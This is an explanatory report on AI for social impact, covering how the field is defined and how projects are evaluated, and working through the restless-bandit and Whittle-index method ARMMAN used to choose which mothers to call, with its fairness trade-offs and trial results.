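# AI for Social Impact in Healthcare and Conservation: Aims, Evidence and Risks

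## What AI for social impact is and what it promises

AI for social impact means building and deploying artificial intelligence mainly to address a social or environmental problem, such as deaths in childbirth or elephant poaching. Many people call it AI for social good. A university group or technology company usually writes the software, while a partner organisation (a non-profit, a clinic, a park authority or a government agency) runs the service that uses it. Beneficiaries are the people the service is meant to help, and they seldom work for either organisation. Stakeholders include beneficiaries, the staff who use the system and anyone else it affects. Some of them are people nobody meant to serve or watch, such as a villager gathering firewood in front of a camera that rangers put up to catch poachers.

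*AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) traces one long-running research programme from police patrols at Los Angeles airport in 2007, through ranger patrols in Uganda and Cambodia, to tuberculosis treatment in Mumbai. In each case, there were too few police, rangers or health workers to be everywhere at once.

### Defining the field by its purpose or by its conduct

AI for social impact has no settled definition. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *How to Design AI for Social Good*, found only limited understanding of what counts as such work in practice. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet, in *‘AI for Social Good,’ is everywhere, but who is it good for?*, reviewed existing definitions and found most of them broad and aspirational. They also found that the definitions tended to stress neglected needs and to separate benefit to society from economic return.

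Most researchers who build these systems define the field by its purpose. In *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, Wilder and Zhou (2025) distinguish it by its primary goal, positive impact on society. Perrault and colleagues add that measurable impact must be a main objective, and that the research concentrates on vulnerable groups that cannot afford to commission it and on areas where little AI work has been done. In effect, they ask whether anybody would do the research if it had no social aim.

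Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, give a stricter definition, which openly prescribes how such work should be done as well as what it is for. The systems must be "co-designed with impacted communities", must put equity and inclusion first, and must aim for lasting, measurable improvement in problems that society has historically neglected. This definition excludes a patrol planner that computer scientists build with a park authority without consulting the people who live around the park, no matter how many animals it saves.

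There is a good case for a strict definition, because the word "good" attracts money and goodwill, and under a definition based on purpose, a project can qualify on its stated intentions. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet point to governments that automate welfare payments and present the result as a benefit to everyone. They cite a man in India who starved to death after a technical fault with the identity card that entitled him to food. Such a system could still meet a definition based on purpose, since the officials behind it could sincerely claim a social one.

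But a definition that requires co-design excludes the projects needed to test whether systems work better, or do less harm, when the people they affect help design them. This report therefore uses "AI for social impact" in the purpose-based sense, which includes projects without co-design. The term describes only a project's aim, and whether the project does any good has to be measured.

Some bodies take a position between these two. *Call For Papers And Projects (AI And Social Good)*, from IJCAI, a large AI research conference, makes collaboration with non-profits, community organisations or government agencies an essential feature of a submission. This falls short of co-design, because a health ministry can collaborate on a system that no patient has heard of. Majumdar and colleagues want what is more broadly called participation, which means giving stakeholders a part in deciding whether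 a system gets built, what it aims at and how people use it.

### Staff, expertise and observation

People who promote this work tend to run several promises together. There are three, and they need different evidence.

AI can help health and conservation programmes make better use of scarce staff. In the talk *AI for social impact*, Tambe says the key challenge in all his group's public health deployments is "optimizing limited intervention resources", including choosing which mothers a phone-based health programme should call. In Mumbai, Perrault and colleagues used the city tuberculosis office's records to predict which patients would stop taking their pills, and found that their method would let health workers catch 76% more missed doses than the rules of thumb then in use. In Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park, where 60 rangers at one point patrolled almost 4,000 square kilometres,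 a forecast of where poachers lay snares could help patrols choose which few squares of the map to walk.

AI can also supply expertise where there is none. *AI for social good*, a study by the consultancy McKinsey (Bankhwal, Bisht and colleagues, 2024), reports that people in remote places can now do tasks that once took a specialist, such as identifying a human or plant disease. Majumdar and colleagues cite a project in rural Guatemala that assesses the condition of a fetus in real time, which otherwise takes a trained clinician. In conservation, software can identify the species in pictures from camera traps, which are cameras left in the field and triggered by motion or heat.

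The remaining promise is to do monitoring that people don't have time for. Tuberculosis patients can confirm each dose with a free phone call or an electronic pillbox, and software can review the records of a whole city's patients instead of a health worker watching each one swallow the medicine. A program called SPOT detects people and animals in thermal video taken by a drone over a park at night, which a ranger would otherwise have to watch.

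Using AI to decide which people scarce staff should attend to helps only if those people benefit more than the ones staff would have chosen themselves. A visit to a patient who would have taken their pills anyway is wasted, even if the algorithm predicted the patient's risk accurately. AI that provides specialist expertise should be compared with the care people would otherwise get, which may be none. In a village without a specialist, it could be a large improvement even if it is somewhat worse than one. But if patients can't get treatment after the diagnosis, even an AI as good as a specialist could achieve nothing.

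Observation is useful only if someone acts on what the system detects. Perrault and colleagues acknowledge that a drone cannot stop a poacher, so a ranger still has to go. Observation therefore relies on the same scarce staff as before. It also has the most obvious downside for people who never asked for the system, since a camera that can find poachers in the dark can also find anyone else in the area.

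### From data to deployment

Perrault and colleagues describe their approach as a data-to-deployment pipeline with four stages: immersion, prediction, prescription and field test. Many projects follow some version of it, and stakeholders may or may not take part in the decisions at each stage.

The first stage is immersion, in which the team gathers whatever data exist, often travels to the site, and works out who makes decisions, what those people know, what they can do and what each action requires. Majumdar and colleagues summarise this stage as engaging stakeholders, but the original description is narrower. It aims to understand the problem "from the perspective of the decision-making agent", in practice the ranger, the health worker or whoever manages them. The team models people it cannot reach by making assumptions about them. In the security work, the researchers assumed, pessimistically,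 that an attacker knows the general pattern of the patrols. This is sensible caution about a terrorist, but it teaches the team little about a farmer who sets snares to feed a family. Participation could also change the most during immersion, because the team has not yet committed to a problem or to AI as the answer. Patients might say that they miss doses because getting to the clinic costs them a day's wages, in which case a better list of whom to phone would not solve the problem.

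Next, the team builds a model to predict what it cannot observe directly, such as which areas poachers will target or which patients will lapse. The Mumbai project shows how this can go wrong even with plenty of data. In the records, a run of missed doses often came just before a stretch of good adherence. A naive model would predict that patients who miss doses are about to improve, and would rank them as low priority. A health worker had probably noticed the missed doses and stepped in, but nobody had recorded the visit. The researchers corrected for this using their knowledge of the rules that health workers followed. Staff and patients have this kind of knowledge, so this is a natural stage at which to involve them. They can also help decide what the model predicts and which of their data it may use.

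In the prescriptive stage, an algorithm turns predictions into a plan, such as which route to patrol or which patients to visit today. This is usually done by optimisation. The team specifies a quantity to maximise and the limits on the plan (a patrol has to start and end at its post, and can cover only so much ground), then computes the best plan within those limits. For ranger patrols, the quantity was the expected number of snares found. Choosing that quantity is a value judgement. A resident might want the plan to count how often rangers stop people on the way to a well, and a patient might want visits spread evenly across neighbourhoods. Perrault and colleagues say that fairness had so far been part of the ethos of their partner organisations and was only beginning to come up in the research itself, so until then the partners had been largely responsible for it.

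In the field test, the team compares the plan with existing practice in the real service, and often has to return to an earlier stage. When the researchers gave the Los Angeles transit police schedules for catching fare-dodgers, the officers could not keep to them because trains ran late and passengers fell ill. The team rebuilt the model to allow for interruptions, and in a 21-day test officers using it caught significantly more fare-dodgers than the usual patrols did. The officers' experience changed the system, and passengers could have had a comparable part in it but did not. In a clinic or a park, the people affected could help choose which outcomes count as success, report harm during a test, and be able to stop it.

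### How many projects there are

At McKinsey, Bankhwal and colleagues keep a library of AI "use cases", each of which is a type of problem that AI could help to solve. Detecting one disease from images would be a single use case whether one clinic does it or a thousand. The library held about 170 use cases in 2018 and about 600 in a later count. Of the later total, 165 concern health and well-being, and 40 concern life on land, the United Nations development goal that covers most wildlife. Majumdar and colleagues describe this growth as a tripling in the number of projects between 2018 and 2023, from 170 to over 600, but the library does not count projects.

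The growth is probably real, but some of it comes from continued searching. In 2023 the consultants found 13 uses that their first count had missed, even though somebody had already piloted them in 2018. They say the library is not exhaustive. The number of actual projects must be well above 600, since the same study drew on a separate collection of 1,121 applications, most of them in non-profits.

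The library also makes deployment look common, since 492 of its 600 use cases (82%) had at least one deployment. But a single instance anywhere in the world qualifies a use case, and McKinsey's *From job placement to disaster relief* says that most are still in early pilot phases. Deployment looks much rarer when counted by paper. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) surveyed 112 papers on AI agents for social good, meaning systems that plan, coordinate or act towards a goal with some independence. Only 28 of the papers, a quarter, reported any deployment or even a small test, and 82 named no place where the system would operate. The survey coded only titles and abstracts, so some papers may have had a setting that they did not mention there. The two figures are compatible because somebody has tried AI at least once on most kinds of problem, even though most proposals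 never reach users.

### What a test can show

Deployment is a weak sign of benefit. Züger, State and Winter (2026), who propose a way to audit such projects in *Impact Matters!*, complain that nobody evaluates the impact of many deployed systems. Wilder and Zhou, who work in the field, agree that researchers often treat deployment as the end of their work. They describe three ways of testing a system on real people and the evidence each can provide.

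A pilot is a small first deployment. It can show whether the system runs in the setting, whether staff and beneficiaries will tolerate it, and what breaks. Because it is small and closely watched, a failure hurts fewer people. The team can change the system during the pilot and doesn't have to decide in advance what to measure. This flexibility makes a pilot useful but also poor evidence of the system's effect, so Wilder and Zhou want authors to say plainly when a study is a pilot and to limit their main claims to feasibility and lessons learned.

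Perrault and colleagues report a pilot of HEALER, an algorithm that chose which homeless young people in Los Angeles should train as peer leaders and pass on advice about HIV. The information reached about 75% of the other youths in HEALER's groups, compared with 25% where the organisers picked the young people with the most friends. Between 30 and 40% began testing for HIV in HEALER's groups, compared with none where the organisers chose. These large differences made a strong case for a proper trial, but the groups of 60 came from different centres, and differences between the centres or their staff may explain part of the result.

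A randomised trial deals with that problem by assigning people or sites to the system or to a comparison by chance. With enough of them, the two groups should differ only by luck in everything except the system, and statisticians know how large a difference luck can produce. A gap well beyond that size can be credited to the system. Wilder and Zhou want AI researchers to adopt the safeguards that medicine and economics already use:

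- Preregistration: the team publishes its outcomes and its method of analysis before collecting data, so that it cannot hunt through the results afterwards for something that looks like success.
- A power calculation: the team works out beforehand how small an effect the trial could detect. A trial with too few people wastes their time and the partner's.
- A plan, also fixed in advance, for asking whom the system helps more or less. Comparing many subgroups will turn up false differences by chance alone.

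Algorithms add complications to randomised trials. If a whole hospital uses a system, the trial has to randomise hospitals, because staff cannot keep the system from affecting half of their patients. A trial is harder still when the algorithm only determines who receives something else, such as a phone call or a home visit. A fair comparison then needs several whole populations, some served by the algorithm and some not, but a partner organisation often has only one. Some statistical methods work within a single population, but they require further assumptions.

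When a partner will not randomise, researchers often compare outcomes before and after launch, but other things also change over time. Wilder and Zhou illustrate this weakness with a hypothetical organisation whose results were already improving when the system arrived. To put invented numbers on their example, suppose attendance at a clinic climbs steadily from 50% to 60% over the year before launch, then stays at 62% throughout the following year. Average attendance rises from 55% to 62%, so the system seems to have added seven points. But if the old trend had continued, attendance would have climbed from 60% to 70%, averaging 65%. Compared with that trend, the system lowered attendance by three points.

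To measure a system's effect, a team has to estimate what would have happened without it. At the least, the team can extend the earlier trend and compare the results with it, a method known as interrupted time series. This assumes that the trend would have continued, which may not be true. Comparing with a similar clinic that lacks the system is more reliable, provided that results at the two clinics would otherwise have changed in parallel. Early work at Los Angeles airport made neither comparison. Perrault and colleagues report that police there made significantly more seizures of firearms and drugs after the patrol software was introduced, but acknowledge that the system was especially hard to evaluate. The software may well have caused the increase, but more smuggling or more thorough searches could equally have done so, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate these explanations.

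Careful evaluation has also been a poor choice for a researcher's career. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs a conference track for this field, and under its call for papers (AAAI, 2024), a paper that relied on existing methods got the lowest grade for novelty. Its example was a paper presenting a new experimental design and evaluation procedure. A paper did not need top marks on every criterion, but the grading still gave doctoral students a reason to avoid such work. The call from AAAI (2026), for a track that Perrault and Wilder now chair, drops the novelty criterion and gives credit for evidence on when and why AI improves outcomes in practice.

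### Proxies

Even a perfect randomised trial measures only what someone has recorded. The airport patrols were meant to prevent attacks, but attacks are so rare that years could pass without one under any schedule. Seizures are easy to record, so they served as a proxy for prevention.

Projects rely on proxies because the outcome that matters may be rare, slow to appear or expensive to track, while a digital platform records its own use at no extra cost. Wilder and Zhou give the example of health messaging, where studies often measure whether people engage with the messages because it is much harder to follow up and see whether they are healthier. In conservation, a common proxy is the number of snares that rangers find per kilometre walked. This number rises when patrols search in better places, but also when poachers lay more snares, and it does not measure how many animals there are.

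A proxy is only as good as its link to the real outcome, and that link can fail. For example, a mother may listen to every message about iron tablets but have no way of getting any. Wilder and Zhou would let researchers keep using proxies, but want them to state what evidence connects the recorded number to people's welfare and, where that evidence is thin, to weigh what it would take to measure the outcome itself.

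## How an algorithm decides who gets scarce help

SAHELI, one of the field's most heavily tested systems, was designed to increase how much women listen to health messages. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, runs a programme called mMitra, which sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages of a minute or two, matched to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that roughly 22% drop out within the first three months. A live call from a health worker who can answer questions or fix a practical problem can bring a woman back, but ARMMAN has only a few dozen callers for thousands of women. From April 2022 it used SAHELI to choose whom to call each week.

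In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), who had already built models to predict which women were about to drop out, give two reasons why such predictions are not enough to decide whom to call. The women flagged as high-risk can far outnumber the calls available, and a one-off prediction doesn't help decide whom to call this week and whom to leave until next week. The researchers therefore modelled the problem as a restless bandit.

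### The restless bandit

The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler in front of a row of machines can pull only a few arms at a time and wants the highest total winnings. In a restless bandit, the machines also change while nobody is playing them, just as women start and stop listening whether or not anyone phones them. Researchers have proposed the same model for planning ranger patrols and for deciding which prisoners to treat first for hepatitis C.

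In ARMMAN's case, the planner can call at most K of N women each week. A woman's state that week is engaged if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and disengaged otherwise. The planner has two possible actions for each woman, to call her or not. Four transition probabilities give her chance of being engaged next week from each state, with and without a call. The reward is 1 for every week in which a woman is engaged and 0 otherwise. The planner wants the largest expected total reward over all women and all future weeks, where a reward next week counts as β times the same reward this week. The discount β is slightly below 1.

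Without a limit on calls, the planner could consider each woman separately. With only K calls available, the planner must consider them together, because calling one woman leaves one fewer call for the others. The best choice this week also depends on what state each woman is likely to be in later, and thirty women can be in more than a billion combinations of states. Finding the best plan is PSPACE-hard, which in practice means that nobody knows an exact method that stays usable as the number of women grows.

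### The Whittle index

In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut that most people working on restless bandits still use. It introduces a hypothetical subsidy, measured in engaged weeks, that the planner receives for not calling a particular woman this week. The planner should still call if the subsidy is tiny and a call would help her a lot, but not if the subsidy is large enough. The Whittle index is the smallest subsidy at which not calling her is as good as calling her. It measures the long-run value of a call to her, and each week the planner calls the K women with the highest index.

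Whittle relaxed the rule of at most K calls every week to K calls on average. A single subsidy for not calling can then limit the number of calls, and the planner can assess each woman separately by whether calling her is worth more than the subsidy. The work of computing the scores therefore grows only in proportion to the number of women. The method requires the problem to be "indexable", meaning that as the subsidy rises, the planner should only ever switch from calling to not calling, never back. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021) note in *Planning to Fairly Allocate* that this is often hard to prove. When it holds, along with some further technical conditions, the policy gets closer to the best possible one as the numbers of women and calls grow together.

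A simplified case shows what goes into the index. Suppose that a call changes nothing for a woman who is already engaged, and that she stays engaged from one week to the next with probability q. A disengaged woman re-engages with probability p if nobody calls and a if somebody does. Write V₁ for the best total that the planner can expect from now on if she is engaged, subsidies included, and V₀ for the same total if she is disengaged. With a subsidy m, the two options for a disengaged woman are worth:

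Leave her alone: m + β[pV₁ + (1 − p)V₀]

Call her: β[aV₁ + (1 − a)V₀]

The index is the m that makes these equal, which gives m = β(a − p)(V₁ − V₀). It remains to find V₁ − V₀, the advantage of having her engaged now. For an engaged woman a call is useless, so the planner takes the subsidy, and V₁ = 1 + m + β[qV₁ + (1 − q)V₀]. For a disengaged woman, leaving her alone is by definition as good as calling, so V₀ = m + β[pV₁ + (1 − p)V₀]. Subtracting one equation from the other gives V₁ − V₀ = 1 + β(q − p)(V₁ − V₀), and therefore V₁ − V₀ = 1/(1 − β(q − p)). Putting this back into the expression for m gives the index:

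W = β(a − p) / (1 − β(q − p))

The numerator is the extra chance that a call re-engages her, discounted by one week because the effect shows up the next week. Dividing by the denominator multiplies that chance by the discounted number of extra engaged weeks that result from re-engaging her. So a call is worth more if it is likely to work and if its effect lasts.

Take three disengaged women and set β at 0.9.

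| Woman | p | a | q | Chance of staying disengaged without a call | Immediate effect of a call (a − p) | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

If only one call can be made, each ranking method picks a different woman. Ranking by risk puts C first because she is the most likely to stay disengaged. Ranking by immediate effect puts A first because a call raises her chance of listening next week by 40 percentage points. Ranking by the Whittle index puts B first. She is somewhat less likely than A to respond, but she tends to keep listening once she re-engages, and re-engaging her is worth about 3.6 discounted weeks, compared with 1.6 for A. C has by far the lowest index because a call hardly changes what she does.

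The model ARMMAN used includes a separate probability for calls to engaged women, so a woman who is still listening can get a call to keep her from lapsing.

### Learning the probabilities

Nobody knows p, a or q for a woman who has just enrolled. ARMMAN has the information a health worker collects at registration, such as her age, education, income bracket, stage of pregnancy, number of children, language and who in the family owns the phone. It also has listening records for women who enrolled earlier.

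Mate and colleagues grouped 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how they behaved in weeks without a call. They pooled the records within each cluster to estimate the effect of a call, because almost none of the women had received enough calls to be studied individually. Then they trained a model to place a new woman in a cluster from her registration details. With 40 clusters and two states, engaged and disengaged, there are only 80 possible scores. Two disengaged women in the same cluster therefore get the same priority, even if they disengaged for different reasons, such as losing interest or losing a phone.

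The weak point is *a*, the chance of re-engaging after a call. The index is proportional to *a* − *p*, so the whole ranking depends on *a*, the quantity with the least data. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) examined deployments in which more than 80% of the women never received a call. The researchers had to assume that these women would respond to a call in the same way as called women who otherwise behaved similarly. But women who behave alike without a call may respond quite differently to one.

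There are two main ways to train the predictive model. In two-stage learning, the team first fits the model to make the sequences of states in the old records as probable as possible, ignoring how the programme will use its predictions. It then computes the Whittle indices from those predictions. But some errors matter much more than others. If the model puts B's chance of staying engaged at 0.65 when it is really 0.9, her index falls from 0.96 to 0.53 and she drops below A. An error of the same size for C, 0.25 instead of 0.5, lowers her index from 0.08 to 0.05, but she was already last. A measure of average accuracy counts the two errors equally, although only the error for B sends the call to the wrong woman.

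Decision-focused learning trains the model to improve the choice of whom to call. The model predicts probabilities, which give the indices that determine whom to call. The team scores those choices by the listening they would have produced, then adjusts the model to raise the score. This requires working out how a small change in the model would change the score, and *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) addresses two obstacles to doing so. The first is that the list of the top K women changes in jumps, so a small change in the model usually has no effect on who is on it. During training, the researchers replaced the list with a softer rule that gives every woman a probability of a call, which rises with her index. The second is that programmers usually find the index by trial and error, which gives no formula to differentiate.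 But once the index is known, it satisfies a set of linear equations like the ones above, which show how it changes with the probabilities.

The new policy's score is an estimate, because staff weren't following that policy when they made their calls. The team calculates it from old records, giving more weight to cases where the new policy would probably have made the same calls as staff. If there are few records, the estimate can be very noisy.

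Wang and colleagues compared the methods on stored ARMMAN data, using groups of 639 women and 18 calls a week for seven weeks. Two-stage learning predicted behaviour more accurately, but its 126 calls led to only about 15 more messages heard than making no calls, which was no better than choosing women at random. Decision-focused learning led to about 50 more than making no calls. The training method also affected which women were chosen. Of those chosen under two-stage learning, 13% had already given birth, compared with 2.8% under decision-focused learning.

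Field results also suggest that predictive accuracy is a poor guide to how well a system works. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* compared three deployments and found the smallest prediction errors in May 2022, but the system had prevented more drop-off in April 2021. Another measure ranked the deployments in the same order as their results. For the 200 women with the highest predicted indices, it measured how far each woman's predicted place was from her place in a ranking made afterwards from observed behaviour. The average distance, as a fraction of the list's length, was 0.44 in April 2021, 0.49 in May 2022 and 0.50 in January 2022, when the system did worst. Three deployments are too few to establish a rule, and the later ranking relied partly on guesses about women whom nobody had called. A list in random order would score close to 0.5, so even in the best deployment the women at the top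 were only moderately closer to their proper places than chance would have put them.

### The responsive or the worst-off

Even if the probabilities are right, it is debatable whether B should get the first call. With no calls, a woman's long-run share of engaged weeks in this model is p/(1 − q + p), which is 50% for B, 17% for A and 9% for C. The index therefore ranks B first even though she would be engaged more often than A or C without any calls.

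The case for doing so is that calling C achieves little. A call brings her back one time in twenty, and she soon lapses again. If the messages help women look after themselves and their babies, calling C ahead of B means that fewer women get that help, and the women who miss out are also poor. Herlihy and colleagues describe this as the utilitarian view, which seeks the greatest total benefit. They contrast it with an egalitarian view, that everyone should get an equal share of the help, and a prioritarian view, that the worst-off should come first.

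One argument for putting the worst-off first is that they may also gain the most, in which case there would be no trade-off between helping the neediest and doing the most good. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) tested this with data from five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training and small school classes in the United States, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more on average, but the uncertainty was wide, and the job training trial showed no visible relationship between risk and benefit. Choosing people by risk is probably better than drawing lots, but risk is a weak guide to who benefits.

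They then compared choosing people by risk with choosing them by predicted benefit. With the data the trials had actually collected, predicted benefit was clearly better only in the trial on class sizes. The other four either had too few people or had recorded too little that could predict who would respond. When the researchers gave the model part of the outcome in advance, which no real programme can do, choosing by benefit produced significantly more total welfare in all five. This was true even for a planner who gave extra weight to people at high risk. Where choosing by benefit worked at all, risk usually became the better basis only if the planner valued a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at the 25th.

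So the usual utilitarian argument against calling C is sound if the programme can tell who will respond, but often it can't. This matters for ARMMAN because how people respond to a call is what it knows least about. Sharma and Wilder also point out that their comparison judges a policy by its results. Someone who thinks the neediest have a claim to help, even if it works less well for them, has no reason to accept that test.

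Another objection is that neglect can cause unresponsiveness. *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) describes a trap in which some people never hear from a health worker, slide into a bad state where help achieves little, and so never get picked later. It warns that this can happen to whole regions. Herlihy and colleagues report that index policies tend to give all the help to a small group. ARMMAN allows each woman only one call within a set number of weeks, which spreads the calls a little, but not as far down the list as C.

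There are several proposals for softening this:

- Guarantee everyone a minimum chance of help. Herlihy and colleagues' method, ProbFair, gives each person a fixed probability of being chosen, never below a set floor, and maximises total benefit within that limit. With 3,000 women and 300 calls a week, a floor of 2% would commit 60 of the calls.
- Share help in line with the difference it makes. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) bases each person's share on how far intervention raises their long-run chance of being in the good state. If one compares a call every week with no calls, that difference is 33 percentage points for A, 30 for B and 8 for C. In strict proportion, C would get about a tenth of the calls.
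- Aim for equal outcomes, as *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) does.
- Keep the people chosen similar to the population as a whole. Singh, Tambe and Taneja, in *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the two diverge.

A planner who tried to equalise outcomes could use every call on C and still fail, because she would be engaged only 17% of the time even with a call every week, while B reaches 50% with none. Partly for this reason, Herlihy and colleagues chose to equalise access instead, by guaranteeing everyone a minimum chance of help. They also argue that clinicians who find it unacceptable to deny some patients any help may abandon an algorithm and go back to taking everyone in turn, which could reduce total benefit more than the guarantee does. In their simulations of patients using breathing machines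 for sleep apnoea, the guarantee reduced total benefit only slightly. Still, a minimum chance of a phone call does little for C if phone calls don't work for her. She may need a different kind of help, such as a home visit or a phone of her own, which a model that only chooses whether to call cannot recommend.

### Better prediction or more capacity

Much of this dispute is over who goes without help, but a programme can also reduce the number of people who go without. It could spend extra money on a better model or on another caller. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares the two using the prediction-access ratio, which is the gain from a small increase in the share of people the programme can help, divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. When the ratio is above 1, the extra capacity does more good. A planner should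 buy capacity as long as the small increase costs less than the ratio times the cost of the small improvement in prediction.

In his basic model, the benefit of help varies between people along a bell curve, and a predictor explains some fraction of that variation. The ratio is γ, the square root of that fraction, divided by the share of people the programme can help. If the predictor explains 1% of the variation, γ is 0.1. With enough help for one person in a hundred, the ratio is 10, so adding capacity is better value than improving prediction unless it costs more than ten times as much. With enough for one in ten, the ratio is 1. For benefits that people either get or don't, such as finding a job, a related formula gives a ratio of about 100 in the one-in-a-hundred case. The intuition is that when help benefits most people, helping two is better than going to great lengths to find the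 one who would benefit most.

Perdomo limits the result to cases where the help mostly does good, planners know their costs, and the statistical model fits. It would not apply to an invasive medical test, where an accurate prediction also protects people from harm.

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) ask the same question in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* about a programme meant to find the people in greatest need. They measure success by the share of the worst-off whom the programme screens. Small improvements in prediction help most when the predictor explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and the programme has just enough capacity for everyone in need. Between these extremes, extra capacity usually helps more than better prediction. In their model, this holds whenever the predictor explains between 15% and 85% of the variation, the programme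 can screen no more people than are in need, and the group in need is neither tiny nor more than half the population.

They tested the theory on German records covering 274,515 jobseekers. About 15% of the jobseekers' spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. The model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed out of work, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. An office that screened the 10% of jobseekers predicted to be out of work longest would have found 28% of the long-term unemployed. To find three-quarters of them, it would have needed to screen about 40% of all jobseekers. The researchers also tried a decision tree simple enough to fit on a sheet of paper, and it reduced the share found by only 1% to 8%. An office could make up for that by screening a few more people, and caseworkers could see how the tree reached its answer.

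These results compare steps of equal size, which rarely cost the same. Screening another tenth of Germany's jobseekers would take a great many caseworkers, whereas a better model might take a few analysts and a data-sharing agreement. When the researchers assumed that prediction was four times cheaper, it became the better buy in many more situations, though not where capacity was very small. The researchers also count a person as a success once the programme has found them, so a call to C counts as a success even though it does almost nothing for her.

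The theory doesn't clearly show whether ARMMAN should hire more callers or improve its predictions. The stored-data experiment allowed calls to 2.8% of the women each week. If the model could explain 1% of the variation in how much a call helps, Perdomo's ratio would be about 3.5, which would favour hiring callers unless they cost much more than better data. If it could explain only 0.01%, the ratio would be 0.35, which would favour improving predictions. Nobody has established which figure is closer to the truth. The formula also assumes a single decision about whom to help, whereas ARMMAN chooses again every week.

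### Whether the reward is the right one

All of these calculations start from a reward that somebody chose. ARMMAN's model counts a week of listening as 1 for every woman. As a result, the algorithm gave similar priority to mothers with very different risks of complications in pregnancy, according to the organisation's staff, who were interviewed for *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024). The staff thought this was wrong because lower-risk mothers often had other resources and people to turn to, so missing the messages mattered less for them.

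Writing a better reward by hand was difficult. Medical risk was only one of the staff's concerns, and some of the hand-written rewards led to even more unfair results. So the researchers tried to infer the reward from the staff's wishes. An expert gives a general instruction to move calls from one group of women to another, and an algorithm rewrites past call records to match. A second algorithm then searches for rewards that would have made the rewritten records likely. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a language model for a similar purpose, though they tested it only in simulation. It turns a written request to favour some group into several candidate rewards, simulates who benefits from each, and keeps the one that best matches the request.

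Both methods make the reward easier to change, which helps staff act on a judgement about whose listening matters most. Staff cannot use either method to check whether that judgement is sound. In both cases, the judgement comes from health experts and not from the mothers.

In the example of the three women, if a week of listening counts r times as much for one woman as for the others, her index is r times as high. For C to overtake B, a week of her listening would have to count almost 13 times as much as a week of B's. That ratio may seem absurd if the two are equally healthy, but it may be too low if C has dangerously high blood pressure and nobody else to warn her about the symptoms. The Whittle index can be computed perfectly in either case, but no theorem about it determines what r should be.

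## Randomised trials of AI-chosen outreach

Between 2020 and 2025, ARMMAN and the researchers behind SAHELI ran a series of field studies. They first tested whether live calls keep women listening, then compared ways of choosing whom to call, and finally surveyed mothers about their health.

*Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes the first check, a pilot that began in October 2020. It divided 6,563 women who a model predicted would lose interest into four similar groups. The pilot excluded women who had hardly ever listened, because in ARMMAN's experience those numbers often belonged to somebody else. By February 2021, 23.3% of the women whom ARMMAN gave no extra contact were listening properly to more than half of the messages they picked up. The figure was 27.7% for women sent a text message, 29.7% for women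 sent a text and then phoned if it had no effect, and 37.6% for women phoned from the start.

ARMMAN tried to phone everyone in this last group, so the pilot is evidence that calls help women who are likely to lapse. It can't show whether it matters who gets a call when there aren't enough calls for everyone.

### Calling by algorithm or in rotation

In April 2021, Mate and colleagues began a randomised trial of 23,003 women in three equal groups. All the women received the automated messages and could request a live call by ringing ARMMAN and hanging up. The first group was offered nothing more. In the second, staff also phoned about 225 women a week chosen by the restless bandit. In the third, staff phoned the same number in order of enrolment, which was ARMMAN's suggestion for choosing women by hand. After seven weeks, staff had phoned about a fifth of the women in each of the last two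 groups. The callers didn't know which group a woman was in.

For each of the seven weeks, the researchers subtracted the number of women engaged that week from the number engaged at the start, then added up the results to get the total "engagement drops". A drop is therefore one lost week of listening by one woman, and a woman who starts listening cancels out one who stops. The group without calls had 1,944 drops. Calls chosen by the algorithm prevented 622 of them (32.0%), and calls in rotation prevented 101 (5.2%).

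The comparison with no calls has a p-value of 0.044, which means that if the calls had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. But this comparison doesn't test the algorithm, because the other group got no calls at all. A very good caller with a badly chosen list might also have beaten no calls.

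Only the comparison with rotation isolates the choice of women, since both groups received the same number of calls from the same staff. Mate and colleagues included the rotation group because ARMMAN would not have needed an algorithm if calls in rotation had worked. The algorithm's group had 28.3% fewer drops than the rotation group (p = 0.098), which the researchers count as significant by using a looser threshold of 10%. They also note that the algorithm did significantly better than no calls while rotation did not (p = 0.740), and conclude that calls may achieve nothing unless they are optimised. That contrast adds little to the direct comparison, because two methods can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold without differing much from each other.

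The algorithm prevented an estimated 521 more drops than rotation did. A rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the data are reasonably compatible with anything from about 100 fewer drops prevented to about 1,100 more (the 95% range). The algorithm probably did better than rotation, but the trial doesn't prove it.

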